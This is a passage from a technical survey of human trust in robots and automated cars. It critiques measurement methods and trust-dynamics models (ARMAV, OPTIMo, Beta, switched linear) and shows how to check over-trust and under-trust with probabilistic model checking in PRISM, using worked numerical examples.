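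A model of trust dynamics needs many ratings from each person, and collecting them interrupts the task. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated team of search robots and reported whenever their trust went up or down. If someone made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did. Malle and Ullman worry that people who see the same twenty items repeatedly will fill them in mindlessly, and they suggest a ten-item version. Frequent reporting may also change the ratings, since a supervisor who must report at least every 45 seconds has a reason to look for changes. Asking only at the end avoids this but depends on memory, and in Desai and colleagues' experiment the final questionnaires did not detect the effect of early failures.

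### Behaviour

Researchers can measure trust through people's behaviour without interrupting them. A car can log every time the driver takes over, and Williams and colleagues logged each time a supervisor changed how widely the search robots spread out. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* lists other measures, including whether people choose manual or automatic control and whether they accept a machine's advice. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that robots could watch for people double-checking the robots' work, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* notes that people usually respond faster on a second task when they trust the system.

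All of these measures depend on more than trust. Suppose a driver thinks the car has an 80% chance of getting round an obstacle, and puts their own chance at 90% when concentrating and 70% when reading a map. The driver takes over when concentrating and relies on the car when reading the map, though their trust in the car is the same. A model that infers trust only from takeovers would give a higher estimate of trust when the driver is reading the map. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* lists workload and risk among the factors that strongly affect the use of automation, so a model needs to include them or hold them constant.

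A yes-or-no decision to rely on a machine also hides differences in trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision even if one thinks the machine is trustworthy and the other does not. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which self-reported trust and behaviour differed considerably. One of those studies called this the "trust reliance paradox", but it is a paradox only if we assume that reliance measures nothing but trust. Checking is just as ambiguous, since a person may double-check because the job requires it, or stop checking because they are tired.

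Trust games seem to offer a finer measure. In the usual version, an investor has $10 and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Economists devised the game for two people, but an experimenter can replace the partner with a robot.

The amount sent is hard to interpret as a degree of trust. Suppose the partner will either return half of the tripled money or keep it all. Each dollar sent then brings back $1.50 or nothing, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff should send everything if the chance of a return is above two thirds, and otherwise nothing. Sending $6 reflects caution, generosity or curiosity as well as trust. It does not show that the investor puts the chance of a return at 0.6. If the partner is a robot, people may also not know what it would mean for it to want money. Getting around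 a truck does not involve wanting money, so this kind of game provides little evidence about trust in a car.

### Signals from the body

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at a real-time trust sensor by combining skin conductance with electroencephalography (EEG). Skin conductance is a measure of arousal because sweat changes how well skin conducts electricity. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

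The participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. On each trial, the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that was correct. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another. The researchers calculated 149 features for each one-second window of recordings from 45 people and trained a classifier for each person. The classifiers labelled about 71% of windows correctly when they used the same 12 features for everyone, compared with about half for guessing. Choosing features for each person raised this to about 79%, although individual results ranged from 62% to 100%.

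The labels are the main difficulty. Akash and colleagues labelled a window "trust" if the detector was in its reliable block and "distrust" if it was in its faulty block, regardless of what the participant pressed. They had checked with a separate online group that people on average trusted the reliable detector and not the faulty one. But a faulty detector also makes a task more confusing and annoying, and the classifier could be detecting confusion or annoyance instead. Each person also completed one block before the other, so the classifier could partly be separating early windows from late ones. The windows overlapped by half, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so many test windows shared data with training windows. This probably made the accuracy look higher than it would be on data from another day.

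Guo and colleagues used participants' own trust ratings as labels. Thirty people took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks while sensors recorded their heart, skin and muscle activity. A classifier sorted their trust into three levels with 81.1% accuracy. A measure of how well the stacking was going reached 73.1% alone, so the sensors added eight percentage points. Trust and mental workload were both highest in the hardest condition, where the camera picture was upside down, so a classifier that detected only workload would have done quite well. The researchers don't report how they divided the data for training and testing, so it is unclear how well the system would work with a new person.

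*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) examines perceived risk, which is related to trust but not the same. A model based on skin conductance, which reflects sweating, was 70.6% accurate on its training data but 55.5% accurate on test data. A model that used only the car's movements did better on the test data, with 62.9% accuracy.

The direction of the link between workload and trust also varies. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower workload, goes with higher trust, whereas workload and trust rose together in the block-stacking task. A sensor calibrated to estimate trust on one task could therefore mistake high trust for low trust on the other.

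Eye measurements have similar problems. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) gave 30 people three music recommenders of different accuracy. Accuracy predicted both trust and a slow brain rhythm called theta, but pupils widened when a recommendation was better or worse than expected, a response closer to surprise than to trust. Gaze direction measures checking, and it shows only where the eyes point. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's camera recorded a driver as looking ahead when she was probably looking at a phone.

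Some newer systems estimate trust by combining bodily signals with the robot's performance. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes a trust index calculated from task performance and physiological features. Combining them may well improve the estimate, but it makes the index a poor basis for checking calibration, because an index calculated partly from the robot's success will tend to follow that success even when the person's trust does not.

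### From a rating to a probability

A model checker needs probabilities, but a rating of 6 on a seven-point scale is not a probability. The rating is ordinal, so 6 is more than 5, but the gap between them need not equal the gap between 2 and 3. This means averages can be misleading. Suppose everyone gives robot A a 4, while half the people give robot B a 2 and half give it a 5. Robot A has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. If the top three answers were numbered 7, 8 and 9 instead of 5, 6 and 7, the order of the answers would be the same, but robot B would have the higher average, 4.5 to 4.

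Researchers usually average answers to trust questionnaires, even though the answers are ordinal. *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, a questionnaire about trust in other people, is unusual in stating that its scoring treats ordinal answers as continuous. This is often harmless when comparing groups, but turning the result into a probability needs more justification.

Dividing an answer on a seven-point scale by seven turns a 6 into 0.86 and the lowest answer, 1, into 0.14. Subtracting one and then dividing by six turns them into 0.83 and 0. The second rule makes sense only if 1 means certain failure, 7 means certain success and the steps between are equal. Scharowski and colleagues' data make these assumptions hard to believe. Under that rule, the average trust score of 4.10 for the car that drove well becomes 0.52, or about an even chance of completing the drive, even though viewers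 had just watched the car complete it.

Even when a questionnaire asks for percentages, the trust values reported in a study can depend on a number the researchers chose. Williams and colleagues began with the TPS-HRI, a questionnaire answered in percentages, and used each person's average as their starting trust. They then added 5 points for every increase the person reported. Someone who started at 60% and reported three increases would be at 75%, or at 90% if the researchers had chosen steps of 10. The resulting curve is useful for studying the direction and timing of changes, but its height depends partly on the step size.

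A better approach treats the rating as evidence about a hidden level of trust. In a standard ordinal model, trust is a point θ on a continuous line, and cut-points c₁ to c₆ divide the line into seven answers. A person's momentary feeling is θ plus some random noise, and they give the answer whose interval it falls in. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the probability of a 6 is

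P(6 | θ) = Φ(c₆ − θ) − Φ(c₅ − θ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say the cut-points around 6 are 1 and 2, a person with high trust is at 1.5 and a person with low trust is at 0. The chance of a 6 is then 0.38 with high trust and 0.14 with low trust. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule turns a rating of 6 into a 0.74 probability that trust is high. This assumes that people share the same cut-points, which is false if some of them never give top marks to anything.

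That 0.74 is the probability that the person's trust is high, not the probability that the robot will succeed, the person's estimate of that probability, or the probability of reliance. In the earlier delivery example, people sent the robot out 80% of the time with high trust and 30% with low trust. Using those invented figures, the probability of reliance after a 6 is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.3, or about 0.67. Akash and colleagues call their sensor's output the probability that the person will trust the machine at the next moment, but the classifier estimates the probability that a stretch of signal came from the reliable block.

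Checking the formula `P<0.05 [ F (rely & unfit) ]` requires the probability of reliance, and the most direct way to estimate it is to count how often people relied on the robot. If they did so in 45 of the 60 cases where they had just given it a 6, the estimate is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.84. This method requires no assumption about the spacing of the scale, but the cases must be independent and future users must behave like the people in the study. Workload and risk must also be similar, or people who give the robot a 6 will rely on it at a different rate.

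## Mathematical models of how trust rises and falls

A rating of 6 describes a person's trust at one moment. To compute the chance that a driver will rely on a car after ten more incidents, a model checker also needs the trust dynamics, the rule for how trust changes after each success, failure or other event. The two-state delivery chain is a crude example. Most researchers instead treat trust as a number that rises or falls gradually.

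A mathematical model of trust has to reproduce the patterns found in experiments. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) takes two more patterns from earlier work: trust depends strongly on its previous level, and it stabilises as a person gains experience with the same machine.

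Trust depended on the person's own answers as well as the aid's performance. It fell further after the aid failed if the person's final answer was also wrong, and rose further after the aid succeeded if the person had picked the wrong picture unaided. A model whose only input is whether the aid succeeded cannot reproduce either effect.

### Linear time-series models

The oldest family of models comes from an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, setting its pumps and heater to manual or automatic, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each of 60 trials. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose slowly while the plant worked and dropped sharply after pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

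Lee and Moray fitted an equation known as ARMAV, for "autoregressive moving average vector". In the form given by Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, it is

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Perf(t) + A₁φ₂ Perf(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t),

where Perf is the plant's performance, Fault records a fault, a(t) is random noise, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the ratings. The constant φ₁ is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose, to have some numbers, that φ₁ is 0.8 and that a fault takes 2 points off trust at once and does nothing else directly. One trial later trust is still 1.6 points lower than it would have been, and after three trials it is about 1 point lower.

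Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), confirms that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. It also applies a time-series model to reliance, in which trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but the bias is estimated from an operator's own behaviour, so it is not available for a new operator.

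Later linear models have different inputs. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clears a table while a person watches and may step in. Trust after an event e follows a normal distribution with mean α_e × (previous trust) + β_e. The constants α_e and β_e differ depending on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened, so gains and losses can have different sizes. The researchers estimated the constants by Bayesian sampling, which gives a range of plausible values for each. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) models trust jointly with the supervisor's engagement in a second task, tracking a target on a screen. Including the second task is sensible because workload strongly affects reliance.

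Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they found. Their model predicts trust from the searcher's capability and strategy, and allows for leftover error that carries over from one trial to the next. It worked better for the group in which capability changed from trial to trial than for the group in which it stayed constant for 21 trials at a time.

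In all these equations, a given failure reduces a given level of trust by the same amount on the robot's tenth job as on its thousandth, so they don't capture how trust settles with experience. Predicted trust can also fall outside the scale unless the modeller limits it.

### OPTIMo

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model of Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, infers a person's trust, which cannot be observed directly, from what the person does. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probability rules that repeat at every time step. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, applies it to people supervising a simulated drone that follows coastlines, roads and forest paths. The supervisor can take over the steering at any time.

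In each three-second step k, the model takes in the drone's performance p, where 1 means no failures and 0 means constant failure. It first moves its estimate of trust t according to

t_k ~ Normal( t_{k−1} + b + c p_k + d (p_k − p_{k−1}), σ² ), restricted to the range 0 to 1.

It then corrects the estimate using the supervisor's behaviour. The probability of a takeover is

S( b′ + c′ t_k + d′ (t_k − t_{k−1}) + g e_k ), with S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

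where e_k is 1 if the supervisor had another reason to take over, such as switching the drone to a new target. Similar rules cover button presses reporting that trust has gone up or down, and occasional ratings. Bayes' rule combines all this evidence, as it did for the delivery robot.

For one participant, Xu's fitted values were b = −0.0089, c = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. With these values, good performance raises the participant's trust by 0.0064 per step. A failure after good performance lowers it by 0.0118, and each further failed step lowers it by 0.0089.

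With these numbers, gains and losses in trust balance when the drone performs well about 58% of the time (0.0089/0.0153). Unless the person's own behaviour corrects the estimate, a drone that performs well 70% of the time ends up with nearly complete trust in the long run, and one that performs well 50% of the time ends up with almost none. A modeller who used this equation to look for over-trust would therefore find it for every mediocre drone that performs well more than 58% of the time.

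The same participant's takeover rule is nearly all-or-nothing. If trust is steady and there is no outside reason to take over, the probability of a takeover is 0.996 when trust is 0.80 and 0.004 when trust is 0.87. Five short sessions probably cannot establish such a sharp boundary.

Xu fitted a separate model to each of 21 robotics researchers by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden trust and adjusting the model's constants. Each model was trained on the person's first five sessions and tested on the last five. The root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.12 when each step of the model covered a whole session. Separate ARMAV models for each person did much worse, with an RMSE of 0.32, but each was fitted to only five ratings. A single ARMAV model for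 everyone reached 0.14, using performance data that a robot in the field would not normally have.

OPTIMo did less well at tracking changes in trust ratings. Its predictions correlated significantly with the ratings of only a third of participants, even at a lenient 10% significance threshold. A running total of each person's "trust gained" and "trust lost" presses correlated significantly for 38%. With five test ratings per person, neither figure is very informative.

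Takeovers may also be weaker evidence of trust than the model assumes. When participants flew the same routes a second time, they took over about as often as before, but their trust ratings had changed noticeably.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model needs only the robot's record of successes and failures. It treats a person's trust as following a Beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the mean, α/(α + β). After each task,

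success: α increases by w_s

failure: β increases by w_f.

If both weights are 1, this is the standard Bayesian estimate of a success rate. Unequal weights let failures count more than successes.

A person who starts at α = β = 2, with w_s = 1 and w_f = 3 (weights invented for illustration), has an initial trust of 0.5. Five successes raise it to 7/9, or 0.78, and one failure then lowers it to 7/12, or 0.58. Ten further successes bring it to 17/22, still slightly below 7/9, so regaining the earlier level takes eleven.

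In general, undoing a failure takes (w_f/w_s) × (α/β) successes, using the values of α and β just before the failure. In the example this is 3 × 3.5, or 10.5. The ratio α/β is larger when trust is higher, so recovery then takes more successes, even though the failure lowers trust less. After 50 straight successes, trust is 52/54, or 0.96, and a failure lowers it by only 0.05, compared with 0.19 in the first case, but returning to 0.96 takes 78 successes.

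A success can change trust more than a failure does, even when w_f is greater than w_s. With the same weights, someone at α = 1 and β = 9 has trust of 0.10. A success raises it by 0.08, whereas a failure lowers it by only 0.02 because it is already close to zero.

If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust settles at

r w_s / ( r w_s + (1 − r) w_f ).

With the invented weights, trust in a robot that is 90% reliable ends up at 0.75. For the reasons given earlier, ratings don't justify reading trust as an expected success rate. If they did, this person would under-trust the robot however much they saw of it. Guo and Yang found that w_f was greater than w_s for most people, so a modeller who converts people's trust values into probabilities will tend to find under-trust.

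Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people flew four simulated drones while also checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang left out one person at a time and used the other 38 to learn which starting values and weights were common. They then found the most probable values for the person left out, using that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that.

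The Beta model's average RMSE was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison puts OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang limited all three models to the robot's performance history, which removed the takeovers that OPTIMo uses as evidence. They also did not compare the Beta model with a baseline that repeats the person's last rating, which might have done well because most people's trust stabilized during the experiment.

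More frequent ratings reduced the error, which was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. The length of the initial run mattered less. The error was 0.076 with five initial ratings and 0.068 with forty.

The model assumes that the robot's ability is constant and that each task ends in a clear success or failure. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes the second assumption by updating trust at every moment of a task from a continuous score. For example, trust in a self-driving car could fall a little when it drifts towards the lane marking and a lot when it hits something.

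### Switching between good and bad performance

Williams and colleagues return to linear equations but use different ones for good and bad performance. Their model, published in October 2025, is

T[k+1] = A T[k] + B P[k] + G.

T is trust as a percentage, and P is the rate at which the search robots have recently found survivors, minus a longer-run average. The constants A, B and G have one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or more. Four other sets of values apply only at the ends of the scale, to keep trust between 0% and 100%.

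The model takes in new data only when the supervisor reports their trust or the robots send an update. The robots send an update when the share of survivors found has changed enough since the previous one. A supervisor who reports nothing may have steady trust or may just be busy.

Williams and colleagues estimated the constants by least squares from each of 51 people's first full session and tested them on the second. They fitted one model to each person, one to everybody, and one to each of three clusters of similar people. In the largest cluster, which they call ambivalent, B was 24.2 for bad performance and 8.9 for good, so a shortfall moved trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus.

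In the cluster labelled pessimistic, B was negative for both. Taken literally, this means that these people trusted the robots slightly less the better the robots performed. It seems more likely that their trust followed something other than the rate of finding survivors, such as the difficulty of the search, and that the fitted value of B has no psychological meaning.

Williams and colleagues compared the models by the largest error each made for any one person. The single model for everybody had the largest error, and the models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters had smaller errors than the individual models. They suggest that the individual models fitted quirks of the first session. This is plausible, but the largest error among the handful of people in the optimistic cluster will usually be smaller than the largest among all 51, even if the cluster model is no better. The average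 error per person would be a fairer comparison.

### People whose trust barely moves

Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had constantly low trust. Four people almost always gave very low ratings, whatever the drones did.

The types are less natural than their names suggest because one of the two measures used to sort people was the Beta model's own prediction error, so an oscillator is partly just someone the model predicts badly. The types also don't match the clusters of Williams and colleagues. Their pessimistic cluster (32.6% of people) contains those who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, whereas a disbeliever has hardly any trust to lose. The ambivalent cluster had 59.2% and the optimistic cluster about 8%. These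 percentages correspond to 16, 29 and 4 people out of 49, so two of the 51 participants seem to be missing.

The evidence that people differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular set of types. In Xu's data, trust ratings depended heavily on who gave them. Lee found that the personal biases in his time-series model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so a short questionnaire might predict some of the difference.

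These differences can change the result of a verification. In the delivery example, each success had a 0.21 chance of winning over a person with low trust, and the probability of high trust within ten deliveries was 0.905. Suppose instead that one person in ten never changes their mind, and that the chance for the other nine is 0.233. The average chance at the first success is still 0.21, but the probability of high trust within ten deliveries falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.767¹⁰), or about 0.84. The formula `P>=0.9 [ F<=10 "high" ]` is therefore true in a model of the average person but false in one that includes the people who will never use the robot.

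### Trust in other tasks and through other people

All the models so far cover a single task. A driver who has seen a car change lanes well will probably expect it to merge well, but may not expect it to park well. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of transfer with an online survey in which people decided whether to hand control to a simulated drone. They found that people apply their impressions of the drone's capability and intention across tasks, and that both impressions correlate strongly with overall trust.

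A model can represent how trust transfers between tasks by treating trust as a function over tasks instead of a single number. Harold Soh and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process, which assigns a correlation to every pair of tasks. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a version that combines the Gaussian process with a recurrent neural network. Suppose the estimates of a driver's trust in lane changes and in merging are equally uncertain at first, with a correlation of 0.8. Evidence that raises the estimate for lane changes by 10 points then raises the estimate for merging by 8. Estimating the correlations requires additional data, and if they are too high, the model will predict that trust transfers between tasks that the driver judges separately.

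People also hear about robots from their teammates. *TIP* (2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", extends the Beta model to teams of several people and several robots. A person's α and β depend on both their own experience and what others report. The idea comes from online marketplaces, where a buyer can check the reputation of a seller they have never dealt with.

In a simple version of this idea, Ben has seen a robot succeed 16 times and fail once, which added 16 to his α and 3 to his β, as in the worked example. Ana has never seen the robot and gives Ben's word half the weight of her own experience. Starting from α = β = 2, she moves to α = 10 and β = 3.5, so her trust is 0.74 before she has met the robot. This method risks double counting, because if Ana passes her view on to Carl, who has already heard from Ben, the same 17 tasks will raise Carl's trust twice.

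### A simulated team

Kalluri (2026) simulated whole teams, without human participants, in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*. The simulated people and robots move around, complete tasks and communicate, and each person's trust rises or falls after the successes and failures they can see. Kalluri varied eight factors and compared their correlations with trust to those in a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments with people.

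| Factor | Range in human data | Simulation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reliability | 0.54 to 0.65 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Robot transparency | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Robot communication | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Person's propensity to trust | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Robot warmth | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.34 | No |
| Person's expertise | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.14 | No |
| Person's time working with robots | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.06 | No |
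| Rate of collaboration | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0.39 | No |

The four matches are weaker evidence than they look because Kalluri had already used the same meta-analysis to set how fast simulated trust grows. The comparisons for transparency, warmth and communication also all use the same human range, which is for robot attributes in general.

The simulation also missed the benchmark for asymmetry. Kalluri gives 1.50 as the human ratio of trust lost through failures to trust gained through successes, but in the simulation total losses were only 0.31 times total gains. Kalluri concludes that a single failure can lower trust more than a single success raises it, while total losses stay below total gains if failures are rare enough. The worked example of the Beta model shows this without a simulation. A failure in that example has three times the weight of a success, but total losses over the 17 tasks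 are only 0.41 times total gains.

Kalluri set initial trust at 70 out of 100 for the least reliable robots and 20 for the most reliable. Trust in the least reliable robots ended highest, at 73, and trust in the most reliable ended lowest, at 38, mostly because of those starting points. The result is therefore not evidence that people come to over-trust unreliable robots.

### Predicting new people

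A safety argument about a car has to cover drivers whom nobody has studied, but most of the prediction errors above come from easier tests. Xu tested OPTIMo, and Williams and colleagues tested their switched model, on later sessions of the people who had supplied the training data. These results show that a model can track a person's trust after training on that person's earlier sessions. Williams and colleagues hope to assign a new person to one of their clusters, which would need much less data than fitting a new model, but they have not tested this on new people.

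The evidence for predicting trust in new people is strongest for the Beta model, because Guo and Yang always left the person they were predicting out of the training data. However, that person still had to give ten trust ratings at the start and one every ten trials afterwards. A robot could ask its owner for these ratings, but someone verifying a car before selling it could not collect them from the future owner.

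Two studies tested their models on people whose data had not been used to fit them. Dekarske and colleagues fitted their models to one group and tested them on the other, and found a moderate improvement in predicting trust on the next trial. But they had rescaled each person's ratings using that person's lowest and highest ratings, which are not known until the session ends. Before developing OPTIMo, Xu fitted a regression to predict how much trust would change after staged events. Its RMSE on new people was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so about 95% of predictions should fall within 0.37 of the truth. An error of 0.37 could make the model predict no gain when trust had risen a lot. Xu judged the model's predictive power to be only moderate and therefore turned to personalised models.

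For verification, it seems better to run the Beta model with the full range of weights found in a group than with one average set. This would give a range of probabilities that includes those for the disbelievers, and a requirement that holds across the range is safer than one that holds only for the average person. The weights would still come from people who spent one hour watching simulated drones on a screen. None of these studies tested a model on a different task from the one it was fitted to, so modeling drivers' trust would require weights fitted to data from drivers.

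## Checking for over-trust and under-trust in a probabilistic model

To check for over-trust and under-trust, a modeller combines the trust dynamics, a model of the robot's ability and a reliance rule into one Markov chain. The reliance rule gives the probability that a person relies on the robot at each level of trust.

### A chain of encounters

In an example with invented numbers, a car and its driver face a series of incidents. Nine in ten are routine, and the car handles 98% of them. The rest are hard, and the car handles only 60%. The driver, when steering, handles 90% of each kind.

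The driver cannot tell the two kinds apart in advance, so in both kinds the driver relies on the car with probability 0.3 if trust is low and 0.9 if it is high. When the driver relies on the car, low trust becomes high with probability 0.5 if the car succeeds, and high trust becomes low with probability 0.8 if it fails. Trust stays the same after a takeover, on the assumption that the driver learns nothing about the car from it.

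The combined chain has eight states, each defined by the level of trust, the kind of encounter and who handles it. The probability of moving from one state to another is the product of probabilities from the three parts. Suppose trust is low, the encounter is routine and the driver relies on the car. The probability that the car succeeds, trust becomes high, the next encounter is hard and the driver relies on the car again is 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.044.

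Across both kinds of encounter, the car succeeds 94.2% of the time when the driver relies on it. Low trust therefore becomes high with probability 0.3 × 0.942 × 0.5, or 0.141, per encounter. High trust becomes low with probability 0.9 × 0.058 × 0.8, or 0.042. In the long run, trust rises as often as it falls, so it is high in 77% of encounters (0.141/(0.141 + 0.042)).

### Misuse and disuse as labels

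In this chain, misuse means relying on the car where the driver would do better, and disuse means taking over where the car would do better. Misuse is therefore reliance in a hard encounter, and disuse is a takeover in a routine one. In PRISM, the modeller can write these definitions as labels:

```
label "misuse" = hard & rely;
label "disuse" = !hard & !rely;
```

The query `S=? [ "misuse" ]` computes the long-run share of encounters that involve misuse. The driver relies on the car in 76% of encounters, so misuse occurs in 0.1 × 0.76, or 7.6%, of them. Disuse occurs in 0.9 × 0.24, or about 21%.

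Disuse is nearly three times as common as misuse, but misuse lowers the overall success rate more. Each misuse lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%, while each disuse lowers it from 98% to 90%. A driver who always made the better choice would succeed in 97.2% of encounters. Misuse lowers that figure by 2.3 percentage points and disuse by 1.7, leaving 93.2%. A driver who always relied on the car would do slightly better, at 94.2%, despite misusing it in every hard encounter. A requirement that limits only misuse can therefore favour the less successful driver.

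*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) equates over-trust with misuse and under-trust with disuse, but they differ in the chain. About 9% of misuse happens when trust is low, and about a third of disuse happens when trust is high, because a driver with high trust still takes over one time in ten. To isolate misuse that occurs with high trust, a modeller can check for `"misuse" & trust=1`. Even then, the underlying problem is low specificity, since this driver's trust is too high only for hard encounters.

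Which choice is better also depends on the stakes. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered medicine successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they drove it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so relying on it earned an average of only 12.5 points. Judged by points alone, every autonomous delivery was misuse, and relying on the robot would have been the better choice only if it had succeeded more than 87% of the time. Yet in the fitted model, people with high trust let the robot make all simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones by itself. They may have thought avoiding the work of driving was worth the lost points. A modeller has to decide whether to count that benefit before labelling their choice as misuse.

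### Why requirements need a time limit

The requirement `P<0.05 [ F (rely & unfit) ]` is false in this example and would be false for almost any car in regular use. Hard encounters keep occurring, so with probability 1 the driver will eventually rely on the car in one of them.

Requirements about under-trust can have the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a common pattern in which every request must eventually get a response. Applied to trust, this pattern would require that whenever trust is low, it later becomes high. The example satisfies this requirement with probability 1, but it would still do so if recovery took a thousand encounters on average.

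A time limit makes both requirements informative. Starting from low trust, the probability of misuse is 0.03 in the first encounter, 0.07 within two encounters and 0.42 within ten, so it stays below 0.05 for only one encounter. The designer could instead require the long-run share of misuse to be below 5%, written `S<0.05 [ "misuse" ]`, but the model also fails this requirement because the share is 7.6%.

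For under-trust, the designer might require that a driver who starts with low trust reaches high trust within ten encounters with probability at least 0.75:

`P>=0.75 [ F<=10 "high" ]`

The probability that trust stays low throughout ten encounters is (1 − 0.141)¹⁰, or 0.22, so trust becomes high with probability 0.78 and the requirement holds. If the driver relied on the car with probability 0.2 at low trust instead of 0.3, that probability would fall to 0.63 and the requirement would fail. A driver who rarely relies on the car has few chances to see it succeed, so a small difference in reliance has a large effect on how fast trust grows.

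### Parametric models

A researcher would have to estimate the 0.3 from data. If people with low trust relied on the car in 18 of 60 encounters, the estimate would be 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.43.

| Chance of relying at low trust | High trust within ten encounters | Long-run misuse | Long-run disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 6.8% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 7.6% | 21% |
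| 0.43 | 0.90 | 8.2% | 16% |

Instead of trying values one at a time, the modeller can leave the uncertain number as a symbol. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) defines a parametric Markov chain as one whose transitions carry polynomials over a set of parameters. If r is the chance of relying at low trust, the probability of reaching high trust within ten encounters is

1 − (1 − 0.471 r)¹⁰,

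where 0.471 is 0.942 × 0.5. This is at least 0.75 whenever r is at least 0.275. The estimate of 0.3 is above that threshold, but the researcher would need about 1,300 independent observations for the confidence interval to exclude 0.275.

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) gives algorithms that check whether a requirement holds for every parameter value in a region, or that divide the region into parts where it holds and parts where it fails. With two parameters, the boundary between those parts is a curve. If u is the chance that a success raises low trust, the requirement holds when r × u is at least 0.137. The example's values give 0.15, so the requirement holds. The delivery study's estimates for simple deliveries, 0.51 for r and 0.21 for u, give 0.107, so it fails. People in that study relied on the robot more readily than the driver in the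 example, but each success was less likely to raise their trust.

A parametric model can also show that two requirements conflict. Keeping long-run misuse below 5% requires r to be below about 0.09, while reaching high trust quickly enough requires at least 0.275. No value of r satisfies both, so making drivers more or less wary won't help. Halving the share of hard encounters to 5% would satisfy both requirements with the original r of 0.3. The driver never relies more than 90% of the time, so misuse could not exceed 4.5%.

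### Interval models

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM accepts intervals in place of single probabilities. When r is between 0.20 and 0.43, the line for low trust is:

```
[] trust=0 -> [0.094,0.203]:(trust'=1) + [0.797,0.906]:(trust'=0);
```

Choosing a value in one interval restricts the values available in the others, because the probabilities of leaving a state must add up to 1, as *Parametric Verification* (2019) explains. PRISM computes the worst and best results over all allowed values, which here give a probability of reaching high trust within ten encounters of between 0.63 and 0.90. The requirement of 0.75 holds for only some of the allowed values, so 60 observations are too few to establish it.

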